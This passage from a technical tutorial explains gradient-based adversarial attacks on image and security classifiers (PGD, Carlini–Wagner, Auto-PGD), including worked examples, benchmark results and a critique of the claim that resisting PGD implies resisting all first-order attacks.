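1. **Random start.** Add to each input value a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. **Gradient.** Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. **Sign step.** Move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of its derivative.
4. **Projection.** Return any value that has left the allowed region to the nearest allowed value.
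5. **Repetition.** Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. **Restarts.** Run the whole procedure again from new random points and keep the best result for each input.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. With a limit of 8 levels, for example, a colour value that started at 120 can't go above 128, so if a step takes it to 129, the projection returns it to 128. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the attack instead steps along the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change if it has become too long.

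Mądry and colleagues used the sign because each value then moves by exactly $\alpha$, however small the gradient, which makes the step size easier to choose. Leaving out the sign can make a test unreliable. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) re-examined a published defence that had been tested with a version of PGD without the sign. The gradients were so small that the attack made little progress, and accuracy under attack stayed at 77%. With the sign restored and 100 steps instead of 50, accuracy fell to 1%.

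### PGD on the same example

The table shows PGD with a step of 0.25 on the two-input model. The run starts at $(0,0)$ rather than at a random point, so that it is comparable with FGSM.

| Step | Point | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.225 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.125 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | −0.1 |
| 5 | (0.75, 1) | 0.1 |

The attack succeeds at the second step. The third step crosses the bend at $x_1 = 0.6$ and brings the margin back above zero. At the new point the gradient is $(2, -0.1)$, so the attack lowers $x_1$ again while continuing to raise $x_2$. From the fourth step on, it alternates between the last two points in the table.

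If the attack returned only its last point, a four-step run would count as a success and a five-step run as a failure, even though the longer run includes every point of the shorter one. An attack should therefore keep the best point it finds. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) didn't do this. When they repeated the original tests of two defences, they saw that the attack had found and discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images in one test and 33% in the other. *AttackBench* avoids the problem by recording every point an attack tries and keeping the best.

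The fixed step also stops the attack from reaching the lowest margin in the square, which is −0.2 at $(0.6, 1)$. A shorter step near the bend would get closer. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes a later variant, Auto-PGD, which shortens its step during the run and then resumes from the best point so far. None of the attacks that Cinà and colleagues ranked first used a fixed step size.

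### What each attack assumes about the loss

FGSM treats the loss as nearly linear across the whole allowed region, while PGD does so only across each step. In the example, the linear prediction is exact for PGD's first two steps and wrong by 0.45 on the third, which crosses the bend. FGSM's single prediction is wrong by 1.2. PGD can also change direction because it computes a new gradient after each step, whereas FGSM takes only one step.

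Short steps also help when the loss curves smoothly. The error of a linear prediction grows roughly with the square of the step length. If PGD covers the distance $\epsilon$ in $T$ equal steps, each step's error is about $1/T^2$ of FGSM's, and the total is about $1/T$, or a twentieth with 20 steps. Each step still relies on a linear approximation, though over a much shorter distance, so Kurakin and colleagues slightly overstate the difference when they write that iterative methods typically don't rely on any approximation of the model.

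Mądry and colleagues found that when the limit is small, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find adversarial examples close to those PGD finds.

### Step size and number of steps

PGD's steps must be short enough for the linear approximation to hold, and there must be enough of them to cross the allowed region. In the two-input example, a step of 1 takes PGD from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, then to $(0,1)$ and back to $(1,1)$. The margin alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 however long the attack runs.

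Steps that are too short or too few cause the opposite problem. An input value can move no further than the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The table compares this distance with $\epsilon$ for Mądry and colleagues' published settings, the basic iterative method and three other tests. In the first, Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. In the second, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked networks that detect phishing addresses and malicious network traffic. The third is the original test of an ensemble defence, which Pintor and colleagues repeated.

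| Test | $\epsilon$ | Step | Number of steps | Furthest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method, ImageNet | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25$\epsilon$ |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33$\epsilon$ |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75$\epsilon$ |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 testing | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5$\epsilon$ |
| Durgule, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 or 0.2 | 0.25$\epsilon$ | 20 | 5$\epsilon$ |
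| Ensemble defence, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 10 | 0.97$\epsilon$ |
| Rajhans and Khawarev, security data | up to 0.30 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.33$\epsilon$ at the largest limit |

The limits of 8 and 16 are in colour levels out of 255, and the image limits below 1 are on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that starts at the original input must be able to move a value by at least $\epsilon$ to reach the edge of the allowed region. After a random start, a value may need to move by up to $2\epsilon$ to cross from one edge to the other. The MNIST setting allows less than $2\epsilon$ of movement, but this matters little in practice because most MNIST pixels are at 0 or 1 and can move in only one direction, so their allowed range is only about $\epsilon$ wide.

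The last two rows show the effect of too short a distance. The ensemble kept 48% accuracy under the original 10 steps, but when Pintor and colleagues ran 100 steps, accuracy fell to zero on the 100 images they tested. Rajhans and Khawarev first found that FGSM did more damage than PGD. On the phishing data, accuracy averaged over limits from 0 to 0.30 was 61.0% under FGSM and 72.5% under PGD. FGSM moved every feature by the full limit, but PGD couldn't move any feature more than 0.10 from its starting point. After varying the step size, Rajhans and Khawarev concluded that this setting caused PGD's apparent weakness.

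Durgule used the same number of steps and the same ratio of step size to limit as Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. The loss levelled off before the twentieth step, which suggests that the attack had enough steps for those networks. Durgule also recorded the step at which each label first changed. This distinguished more robust networks from less robust ones better than the shape of the loss curve did.

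### Random starts and restarts

More steps don't help an attack that has settled at a poor local maximum, but a new starting point may. In the three-input example of the previous section, an attack from the original input raised the loss by 0.12, while the best allowed change raised it by 0.14. PGD with very small steps from a uniformly random point reaches the best change about 14% of the time. With 20 independent restarts, at least one reaches it about 95% of the time.

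In a robustness test, an input counts as misclassified if any restart succeeds. Durgule used three restarts and kept the worst case for each input. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that PGD succeeded more often with three random starts per input, in tests on image classifiers and on models that link images with text.

Restarts multiply the number of gradients an attack must compute. Mądry and colleagues' largest MNIST test used 20 restarts of 100 steps, or 2,000 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM. They used no restarts within a training batch because each image is attacked many times during training, from a new random point each time.

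## The Carlini–Wagner attack: searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for the highest loss. The C&W attack reverses the problem: it requires a wrong label and looks for the smallest change that produces one. For a target class $t$, it tries to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta)=t, \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped earlier attacks. They gave versions for three norms, and the $\ell_2$ version is the best known.

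Finding the smallest change is harder than solving the fixed-limit problem, but the answer is more general. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, point out that it amounts to solving the fixed-limit problem for every $\epsilon$. If the smallest successful change to an image has length 0.4, an attacker can fool the model at any limit of 0.4 or more, but not at a lower one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use these lengths to plot robust accuracy against $\epsilon$, where robust accuracy is the share of images whose smallest successful change is longer than $\epsilon$. They argue that ranking defences at a single limit gives unstable results. When they varied the limit, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under $\ell_2$.

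An accuracy curve drawn from the distances the Carlini–Wagner attack finds can't rise as the perturbation limit grows, whereas accuracy under FGSM can. Like any accuracy measured under attack, the curve gives only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

### Building the $\ell_2$ attack

Gradient descent can't work with the constraint $C(x+\delta)=t$ directly, because the predicted label changes in jumps. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a function $f$ of the logits that reaches zero when the target class catches up with its strongest rival:

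$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ 0\Big)$$

If the target's logit is 2.0 and the largest other logit is 5.5, $f$ is 3.5. Once the target's logit is the largest, $f$ and its gradient are both zero. For an untargeted attack, $f$ is the margin, with negative values set to zero.

The next step moves $f$ from the constraint into the objective, with a weight $c > 0$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

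The distance term pulls the point back towards the original image, and $c\cdot f$ pushes it towards the target class. The earlier L-BFGS attack also combined a distance with a loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) says the two formulations differ only in that C&W replaces cross-entropy with a margin loss. The algorithms also differ in their optimisers and in how they keep pixel values valid.

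L-BFGS has a variant that handles pixel bounds itself, but most optimisers don't. Carlini and Wagner compared three remedies:

- Projected gradient descent clips the pixels after every step. This can disturb an optimiser with momentum, because the point is no longer where the optimiser put it.
- Clipped gradient descent puts the clipping inside $f$. A pixel that has gone well past its maximum then has no effect on $f$, so the gradient of $f$ can't show whether reducing it would help.
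- A change of variables describes each pixel by an unrestricted number $w_i$:

$$x_i+\delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big)$$

Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, every value of $w_i$ gives a valid pixel, so the optimiser can change $w_i$ freely. But pixels near black or white change slowly as $w$ changes. The derivative of a pixel value $v$ with respect to $w$ is $2v(1-v)$, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but about 0.02 at $v = 0.01$. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite $w$, so the library that Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* shrinks the pixel range slightly before converting to $w$.

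With the change of variables, the full attack is

$$\min_{w}\ \Big\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)-x\Big\|_2^2 + c\cdot f\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\Big)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how confidently the network must misclassify the input, measured by how far the target class's logit exceeds the highest other logit. At $\kappa = 0$, which Carlini and Wagner normally used, the attack stops raising the target's logit relative to the others as soon as it ties with the highest of them. At $\kappa = 20$, it continues until the target's logit leads by 20. This requires a larger change to the input, but the result is more likely to fool other models too. Between two MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data, the success rate of transferred examples rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at about $\kappa = 20$.

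Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam was much faster. Each step uses one input gradient of $f$, and the gradient of the distance term doesn't involve the network.

The attack can start from several random points to avoid poor local minima. It draws these points from a ball around the image whose radius is the size of the smallest successful change so far. The attack must also round pixel values to whole levels. Rounding rarely matters for FGSM with a large $\epsilon$, but C&W changes can be so small that rounding undoes them. When this happens, Carlini and Wagner repair the result by adjusting one pixel at a time.

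### Searching for $c$

Leaving pixel bounds aside, suppose that the attack settles before it reaches the decision boundary. The two terms of the objective then balance, so

$$2\delta = -c\,\nabla f(x+\delta), \qquad \delta = -\tfrac{c}{2}\,\nabla f(x+\delta)$$

The change lies along the input gradient, like the best $\ell_2$ step for a linear loss, and $c$ determines the size of the change. If the margin is linear with starting value $m$ and gradient $g$, the attack reaches the boundary when $c = 2m/\|g\|_2^2$.

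The two-input example of the previous section has the margin

$$m = 0.5 - x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 3\max(0,\ x_1 - 0.6)$$

At the starting point $(0,0)$, the margin is 0.5 and its gradient is $(-1,-0.1)$. With $c = 0.5$, the attack stops at $(0.25, 0.025)$, where the margin is still about 0.25 and the label is still correct. By the formula, $c$ must be at least $2 \times 0.5/1.01$, or about 0.99, for the attack to reach the boundary, which it does at $(0.495, 0.0495)$, a distance of 0.498 from the start. For any larger $c$, the minimum of the objective stays at this point because going further adds distance without reducing $f$.

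Gradient descent may still fail to find that minimum if $c$ is too large. The table shows long runs of plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, where each run records the closest misclassified point it finds.

| $c$ | Behaviour | Closest misclassified point | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at (0.25, 0.025) | None | – |
| 1 | Crosses the boundary in small steps | (0.495, 0.0495) | 0.498 |
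| 2 | Jumps back and forth across the boundary | (0.556, 0.056) | 0.558 |
| 10 | Jumps over the misclassified strip | None | – |

With $c = 10$, the first step goes to $(1, 0.1)$, beyond the strip that contains the adversarial examples. FGSM failed in the same way at a limit of 1. Later steps move back and forth across the strip without landing in it.

In this example, PGD first succeeded at $(0.5, 0.5)$, an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.707 from the start. The C&W point is closer because it barely changes $x_2$, which has a tenth of the effect of $x_1$. However, moving both inputs by about 0.455 also reaches the boundary, and this is a smaller change in the $\ell_\infty$ norm because the C&W point moves $x_1$ by 0.495. An $\ell_2$ attack can therefore overstate robustness under an $\ell_\infty$ limit.

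Carlini and Wagner saw a similar dependence on $c$ for MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. They recommend the smallest $c$ that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting change was within 5% of what the best $c$ would give, and in 98% it was within 30%. They find this $c$ with a modified binary search. The version in Nicolae and colleagues' library doubles $c$ until the attack first succeeds, then narrows the interval. In the two-input example, starting from 0.5, one doubling and five halvings would place the threshold between 0.984 and 1.

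Papernot and colleagues mention that fixing $c$ makes the attack faster. But a value that suits one image may fail on another, because $2m/\|g\|_2^2$ depends on the margin and its gradient. It also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the necessary $c$ 100 times smaller. Rony and colleagues cite evidence that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude across inputs and models. Their attack adjusts the weight at every step instead of repeating the whole optimisation.

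### Seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner tested each of seven candidates for $f$, including the logit difference, with all three ways of handling pixel bounds on 1,000 instances. For every instance they ran 20 rounds of binary search over $c$, with 10,000 Adam iterations per round. The table gives their MNIST results for randomly chosen target classes, where $p_t$ is the target's probability. Each cell shows the average $\ell_2$ size of the successful changes and the success rate.

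| Objective | Change of variables | Clipped | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Probability difference | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Probability difference, smoothed | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| $\max(0.5 - p_t,\ 0)$ | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| $-\log(2p_t)$ | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
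| Logit difference | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| Logit difference, smoothed | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The averages exclude failures, so the 3.22 in the second row covers only the 44% of instances on which that objective succeeded. The logit difference succeeded every time and produced the smallest changes of the objectives that did. The method of enforcing the pixel bounds mattered less. For this objective, projection was slightly better than the change of variables, and clipping was about a fifth worse.

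In Carlini and Wagner's table, cross-entropy was the worst of the four objectives that always succeeded, with changes 20% to 27% larger than those for the logit difference. The three objectives that use raw probabilities had much larger gaps and also failed on many instances. Carlini and Wagner claim more than their table supports when they report a factor of three between the best and worst objectives and name cross-entropy as the worst.

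Carlini and Wagner explain the differences by how the slope of $f$ changes between an image and its adversarial example. On the straight line between the two, the target's logit rose almost linearly (the correlation was above 0.9). Softmax turns this rise into an S-shaped probability curve that is nearly flat at the start and steep near the decision boundary. For cross-entropy, they measured an average slope of $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example.

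No single $c$ works at both ends of such a curve. At the start, the balance $\delta = -\tfrac{c}{2}\nabla f$ with $c = 1$ gives a change of only about half a millionth, so $c$ has to be near a million before the attack moves a useful distance. Near the boundary, the slope is about a million times larger, so the same $c$ makes the distance term negligible, and the attack moves towards the target class regardless of how large the change becomes. The average constant found by the search for $\max(0.5-p_t, 0)$ was $10^6$. The logit difference avoids the problem because its slope stays roughly constant.

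For cross-entropy, the explanation depends on which class the loss refers to, and the paper's notation is ambiguous on this point. The cross-entropy of the correct class has a gradient that shrinks with $1-p_y$, which fits the measured slopes. The cross-entropy of the target class, $-\log p_t$, behaves differently, because the logarithm cancels the flatness. When the network is almost certain of the correct class $y$,

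$$\nabla(-\log p_t) = \sum_j p_j\,\nabla(z_j - z_t) \approx \nabla(z_y - z_t)$$

which is the gradient of the logit difference. This probably explains why the fifth objective did almost as well as the logit difference, since $-\log(2p_t)$ differs from $-\log p_t$ only by a constant. (The printed formula has a slip that would make it the logarithm of a negative number.) An attacker can therefore use cross-entropy successfully, but a version that saturates at the original image makes the choice of $c$ much harder.

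### The $\ell_0$ and $\ell_\infty$ versions

The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many pixels change, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner instead run the $\ell_2$ attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. After each success, they compute $g = \nabla f(x+\delta)$ and find the pixel with the smallest $g_i\delta_i$, an estimate of how much its change contributed to the result. They fix that pixel at its original value and repeat until the $\ell_2$ attack fails on the remaining pixels.

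The $\ell_\infty$ norm has a gradient almost everywhere, but only for the pixel that has changed most. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, the distance term pulls back only the first. The second may then overtake it, and the attack can alternate between them without progress. The $\ell_\infty$ version therefore penalises every change larger than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\ 0)$$

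The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1. Whenever the attack gets every change below $\tau$, it multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. Both versions use input gradients of $f$ to choose their direction, so they are first-order too.

In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the three versions always found an adversarial example. For untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_2$ change was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. The advantage under $\ell_\infty$ was smaller. With random targets on MNIST, the average change was 0.16 for C&W and 0.19 for repeated sign steps, while FGSM succeeded only 42% of the time even with no limit on $\epsilon$. When the attacker could choose the easiest target on CIFAR-10, repeated sign steps needed a smaller average change than C&W, 0.0078 against 0.0092.

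Newer attacks find comparable or smaller changes with less computation. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack only 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, whereas C&W usually runs for 10,000 steps for each of several values of $c$. C&W wasn't among the five best $\ell_2$ attacks on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Under $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, it scored 62.5% on their measure of closeness to the best known changes, just below FGSM at 62.9%, and took almost 300 times as long. Some of this time was due to implementations that compute the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes where one would do. These results show that C&W performs poorly with so few passes, but they don't measure its strength at its usual settings.

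### FGSM, PGD and C&W side by side

The table compares the standard forms of the three attacks. FGSM and PGD appear in their untargeted $\ell_\infty$ form, and C&W in its $\ell_2$ form.

| | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Squared distance plus $c$ times the logit difference |
| Size of the change | Fixed limit $\epsilon$ | Fixed limit $\epsilon$ | Minimised |
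| Update rule | $x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ | $\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$ | Adam step on $w$, using $\nabla_w\big(\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c f\big)$ |
| Valid pixels | Clipping | Projection | $\tanh$ |
| Gradients per image | 1 | Steps × restarts, often 20 to 2,000 | Steps × values of $c$, up to 200,000 per target in the test of objectives |
| Output | One point within the limit | The best point found within the limit | The closest misclassified point found, and its distance |

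These choices are largely independent of one another. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks with an attack labeled "CW", but it is PGD run on the C&W loss within a fixed $\ell_\infty$ limit. A second version, "CW+", sets $\kappa$ to 50. Neither searches for $c$ or the smallest change, and both give an accuracy at one limit rather than a distance. Nicolae and colleagues' library includes another hybrid, called the C&W $\ell_\infty$ attack, which drops the distance term and uses $\tanh$ to keep each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and inside the valid range. A "C&W" result at an $\ell_\infty$ limit may therefore come from different algorithms, so readers need to check which one a paper used.

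A fixed-limit attack can also be used to search for the smallest change. Cinà and colleagues doubled or halved $\epsilon$ until they had one limit at which the attack succeeded and one at which it failed, then bisected the interval between them. With this search, Auto-PGD, which was designed for a fixed limit, matched the score of the best $\ell_2$ attack on CIFAR-10.

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, took recombination furthest. They split known attacks into six components: the loss, the norm, the optimiser, the random start, the change of variables, and an optional "saliency map" that reweights the gradient. PGD and C&W differ in the first five, and neither uses a saliency map. Combining the options gave 576 attacks, 568 of them new. On MNIST, they ranked the 192 attacks for each norm by the size of change needed to bring accuracy below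 1%. C&W came 69th under $\ell_2$, where the best combination needed a change half as large. PGD came 49th under $\ell_\infty$. FGSM, PGD and C&W are thus a small sample of the possible first-order attacks, and not always the strongest.

All of these combinations start from the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its input. By the chain rule, the input gradient of any loss on the logits is

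$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\,\nabla_x z_k$$

The loss determines only the weights $\partial L/\partial z_k$. The vectors $\nabla_x z_k$ come from the network and are the same for FGSM, PGD and C&W at any given input.

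## Does resisting PGD mean resisting every first-order attack?

FGSM, PGD and C&W use the same kind of information by definition. Researchers often add the empirical claims that PGD makes about the best use of this information and that a model which resists PGD therefore resists every other first-order attack. Neither claim follows from the definition, because an attack can use gradients badly, as FGSM did in the two-input example. Even if PGD is as strong as any other attack on average, another attack may succeed on images where PGD fails.

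### The argument for PGD as a universal attack

Mądry and colleagues argue for both claims in three steps:

1. PGD runs from different random starts reach different local maxima, but the loss at these maxima is about the same.
2. Other methods that use only input gradients won't find much higher maxima than PGD does.
3. A network that withstands PGD will therefore withstand all first-order attacks.

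The first step rests on an experiment in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", which ran PGD on several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, starting from 100,000 random points in the allowed region and continuing until the loss stopped rising. The final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. Yet the maxima were about as far apart as random points in the region. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. PGD was therefore finding many separate maxima with similar losses.

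Mądry and colleagues call the second step a conjecture. They accept that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist, but argue that first-order methods would struggle to find them, since 100,000 restarts found none. They compare considering only first-order attackers to cryptography's focus on polynomially bounded adversaries, who can solve only problems that take at most polynomial time. They consider first-order attackers a natural equivalent because most optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods.

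A first-order attack may use any rule to choose its next query, including one that immediately queries an adversarial example if the image has one. Resisting every first-order attack would therefore mean having no adversarial examples at all. The conjecture is useful only with some limit on the attacker's computation or prior knowledge, so that it covers attacks someone could design and run without already knowing where the adversarial example is. Cryptographers often support such claims by proving that breaking a system would also solve a well-studied hard problem. Mądry and colleagues have no such proof, and they note that the computational complexity of many machine learning problems is still poorly understood.

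### Accuracy of the PGD-trained networks

Mądry and colleagues then trained networks against PGD and tested them with several attacks. The limits were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD on the C&W loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
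| PGD, longer run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

The longer PGD run was the strongest attack on both networks, even though they had trained on this kind of attack. This fits the conjecture. But on MNIST, most of the gap between 94.0% accuracy under the C&W loss and 89.3% under the longer PGD run comes from computation, since the PGD run used 2,000 gradients per image and the C&W attack used 40. With 40 steps and one start each, cross-entropy lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points more than the C&W loss, and a targeted version of PGD lowered it slightly further, to 92.7%. On CIFAR-10, the C&W loss was one point less effective than cross-entropy despite having more steps.

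These white-box tests cover only a small part of the class of first-order attacks, since they all use FGSM or PGD with some changes to the loss.

Later attacks have lowered these figures only slightly. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on released versions of the two networks and measured accuracies of 88.50% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10, compared with the reported 89.62% and 47.04%.

The conjecture that no first-order attack does much better than PGD has a direct counterexample when the attack uses a different norm from training. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, also kept good accuracy under PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit as large as 4.5. But the gradient-averaging attack of Li, Chen and colleagues reduced a similar network's accuracy to zero at a smaller $\ell_2$ limit, where PGD had little effect.

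Resisting a weaker first-order attack, such as FGSM, is even weaker evidence. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large perturbation limit, the networks overfitted to those examples and had no robustness against PGD.

### What similar losses leave open

The restart experiment compares PGD runs only with other PGD runs. If 100,000 runs produce no outlier, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only maxima that PGD reaches from more than about 3 in 100,000 starting points. Suppose PGD reaches a better maximum only when 20 particular pixel values all start in the upper half of their ranges. About one start in a million meets this condition, so 100,000 starts would have only a 9% chance of finding that maximum. A method that chooses its steps differently might reach it easily.

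A narrow range of final losses can also mean that all the runs stopped short of the maximum by a similar amount. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on Mądry and colleagues' networks, using seven fixed step sizes from $\epsilon/100$ to $2\epsilon$. The loss tended to level off below its highest attainable value at every step size. Their first-order method, Auto-PGD, reached a higher average loss in every case, so the fixed step was partly responsible for the levelling-off.

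Even an accurate estimate of the highest loss may not determine whether the predicted label is correct. With $K$ classes, the label must be correct if the cross-entropy is below $\log 2$, because the correct class then has more than half of the probability, and wrong if it is above $\log K$, because the correct class then has less than $1/K$. For ten classes, the label can be right or wrong when the loss is between 0.69 and 2.30. If the maxima for an image all have a loss of about 1.5, some of them may be adversarial examples and others not.

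Average loss also predicts accuracy poorly across models. Durgule compared two networks adversarially trained with limits of 0.1 and 0.2. After 20 PGD steps at a limit of 0.2, their average losses were 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies differed substantially.

### A convergence proof for a simple network

Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, prove that PGD finds a local maximum in a simplified setting. Their network has $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $m$ units and a single numerical output:

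$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x), \qquad \sigma(u)=\log(1+e^u)$$

The function $\sigma$, called softplus, is a smooth version of ReLU. The attacker maximises the squared error $(y-f(x+\delta))^2$ under an $\ell_2$ limit, starting from a random point. The theorem makes four further assumptions:

- The weights are random, as at the start of training. Each $w_r$ is Gaussian with variance $1/d$ per entry, and each $a_r$ is $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$.
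- The width $m$ is at least of order $d^{5/2}$.
- The limit $\epsilon$ is at most of order $1/(\log m)^2$, and the step size $\eta$ is below both a bound of the same order and $\epsilon^2$.
- The size of the error $|y-f|$ stays between two positive bounds throughout the allowed region.

With high probability, PGD then needs at most on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps to reach a point within order $\sqrt{\eta}$ of a local maximum. The proof uses the fact that the gradient never vanishes inside the region, so each step that stays inside raises the loss by at least a fixed multiple of $\eta$. It also uses the fact that the boundary has no saddle points (flat points that are neither maxima nor minima), where the attack could stall. If the step size then shrinks at a suitable rate, the attack converges to the maximum itself.

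These conditions are far from ordinary practice. For CIFAR-10, $d^{5/2}$ is about 520 million hidden units, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The weights are untrained, but the conjecture matters most for adversarially trained networks. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the step size $\eta$ must also be below 0.01, and the bound on the number of steps is then at least on the order of 10,000.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an attack reaches the highest maximum, and in the earlier three-input example one settled at a lower maximum. Deng and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the similar losses in the restart experiment. In their setting, the local maxima lie closer together when the inputs are scaled down and $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion.

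### Auto-PGD and the step size

Auto-PGD computes one gradient per step, as PGD does, but adjusts its step size during the run:

1. The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, which is enough to cross the allowed region.
2. Each step adds three quarters of an ordinary PGD move to one quarter of the previous move, then projects the result back into the region.
3. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size didn't change there.
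4. After each halving, the attack resumes from the best point so far.

In a 100-step run of Auto-PGD, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first period lets the attack explore the region with large steps, and the later checkpoints let it refine its best point. The user chooses the number of iterations, and the checkpoints depend on it, although *SDM* (2026), which introduces another attack, describes Auto-PGD as needing no preset step size or number of iterations.

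The two-input example shows why halving the step helps. A fixed step of 0.25 left PGD at a margin of −0.1, short of the lowest possible value of −0.2. If PGD instead halves the step three times, without momentum, and resumes from its best point each time, the margin falls to −0.15, then −0.163, then −0.194.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. The six versions used step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$, each with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the C&W loss. The comparison is demanding because the best PGD version varied from model to model, so a tester who ran only one would often have chosen a weaker one. Auto-PGD lost mainly on models where the extreme step size of $2\epsilon$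 worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these models have misleading gradients, so PGD with such large steps acts as a kind of random search.

In Rajhans and Khawarev's tests on security data, ten-step PGD outperformed FGSM only when the step size was at least 0.05, where the largest perturbation limit was 0.30. The claim that PGD is the strongest first-order attack can therefore hold only for PGD with suitable settings.

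### The choice of loss

In Croce and Hein's experiment, the loss mattered more than the step rule. The PGD version that most often performed best reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the C&W loss. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00% and 49.46%, respectively. Changing the step rule lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point, while changing the loss lowered it by about 4.5 points. On the six models trained for $\ell_2$ robustness, the loss made little difference.

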